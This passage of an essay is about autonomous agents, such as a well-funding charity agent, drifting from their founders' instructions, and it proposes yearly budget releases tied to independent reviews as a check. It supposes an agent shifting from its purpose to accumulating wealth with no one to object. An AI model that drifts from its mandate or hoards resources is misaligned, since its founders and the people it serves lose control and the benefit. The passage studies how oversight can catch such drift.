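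Alexander allows one deliberate exception, which resembles the wells agent. A rich philanthropist might set up an automated charity to fund mathematics, which would then pursue mathematics for its own sake. He thinks such entities would matter only in proportion to their money, perhaps 0.1% of the total. But if the charity saves enough for its wealth to grow by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%, its share will rise from 0.1% to half in about 240 years. An agent that drifted from spending money on wells to accumulating it would have the same advantage, with no customers or shareholders to object.

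### Paying by the year

An agent that depends less on money is probably less likely to start drifting. If its budget is secure, it has no investors to satisfy and no reason to prefer hotel wells. It also loses little useful checking in work like testing remote wells, where the people served can't pay or judge the result, though an agent that runs a bakery would lose much more.

Money isn't the only cause of drift. An agent with a secure budget can still lose an instruction in a summary or pick up a bad habit from its notes, and the budget lets it carry on. The institution in the first example, with ten years between one-year lapses, was off purpose about 9% of the time. If a secure budget doubled the time between lapses but made each one last five years, the figure would rise to 20%. A secure budget helps only if it lengthens the time between lapses by a larger factor than it lengthens the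 lapses themselves, which seems unlikely for an agent that nobody reviews.

A founder could get most of the benefit of both by setting aside the whole budget at the start and releasing it one year at a time. Each release would depend on a review that compares the agent's work with the original instructions and includes independent tests of a few randomly chosen remote wells. If each review has an 80% chance of catching a lapse, the average lapse lasts about nine months. With 20 years between lapses, the agent would be off purpose less than 4% of the time. The reviewer should have no use for the agent's services and no power to change its purpose, because an agent that depends on one person's approval may drift toward pleasing that person.
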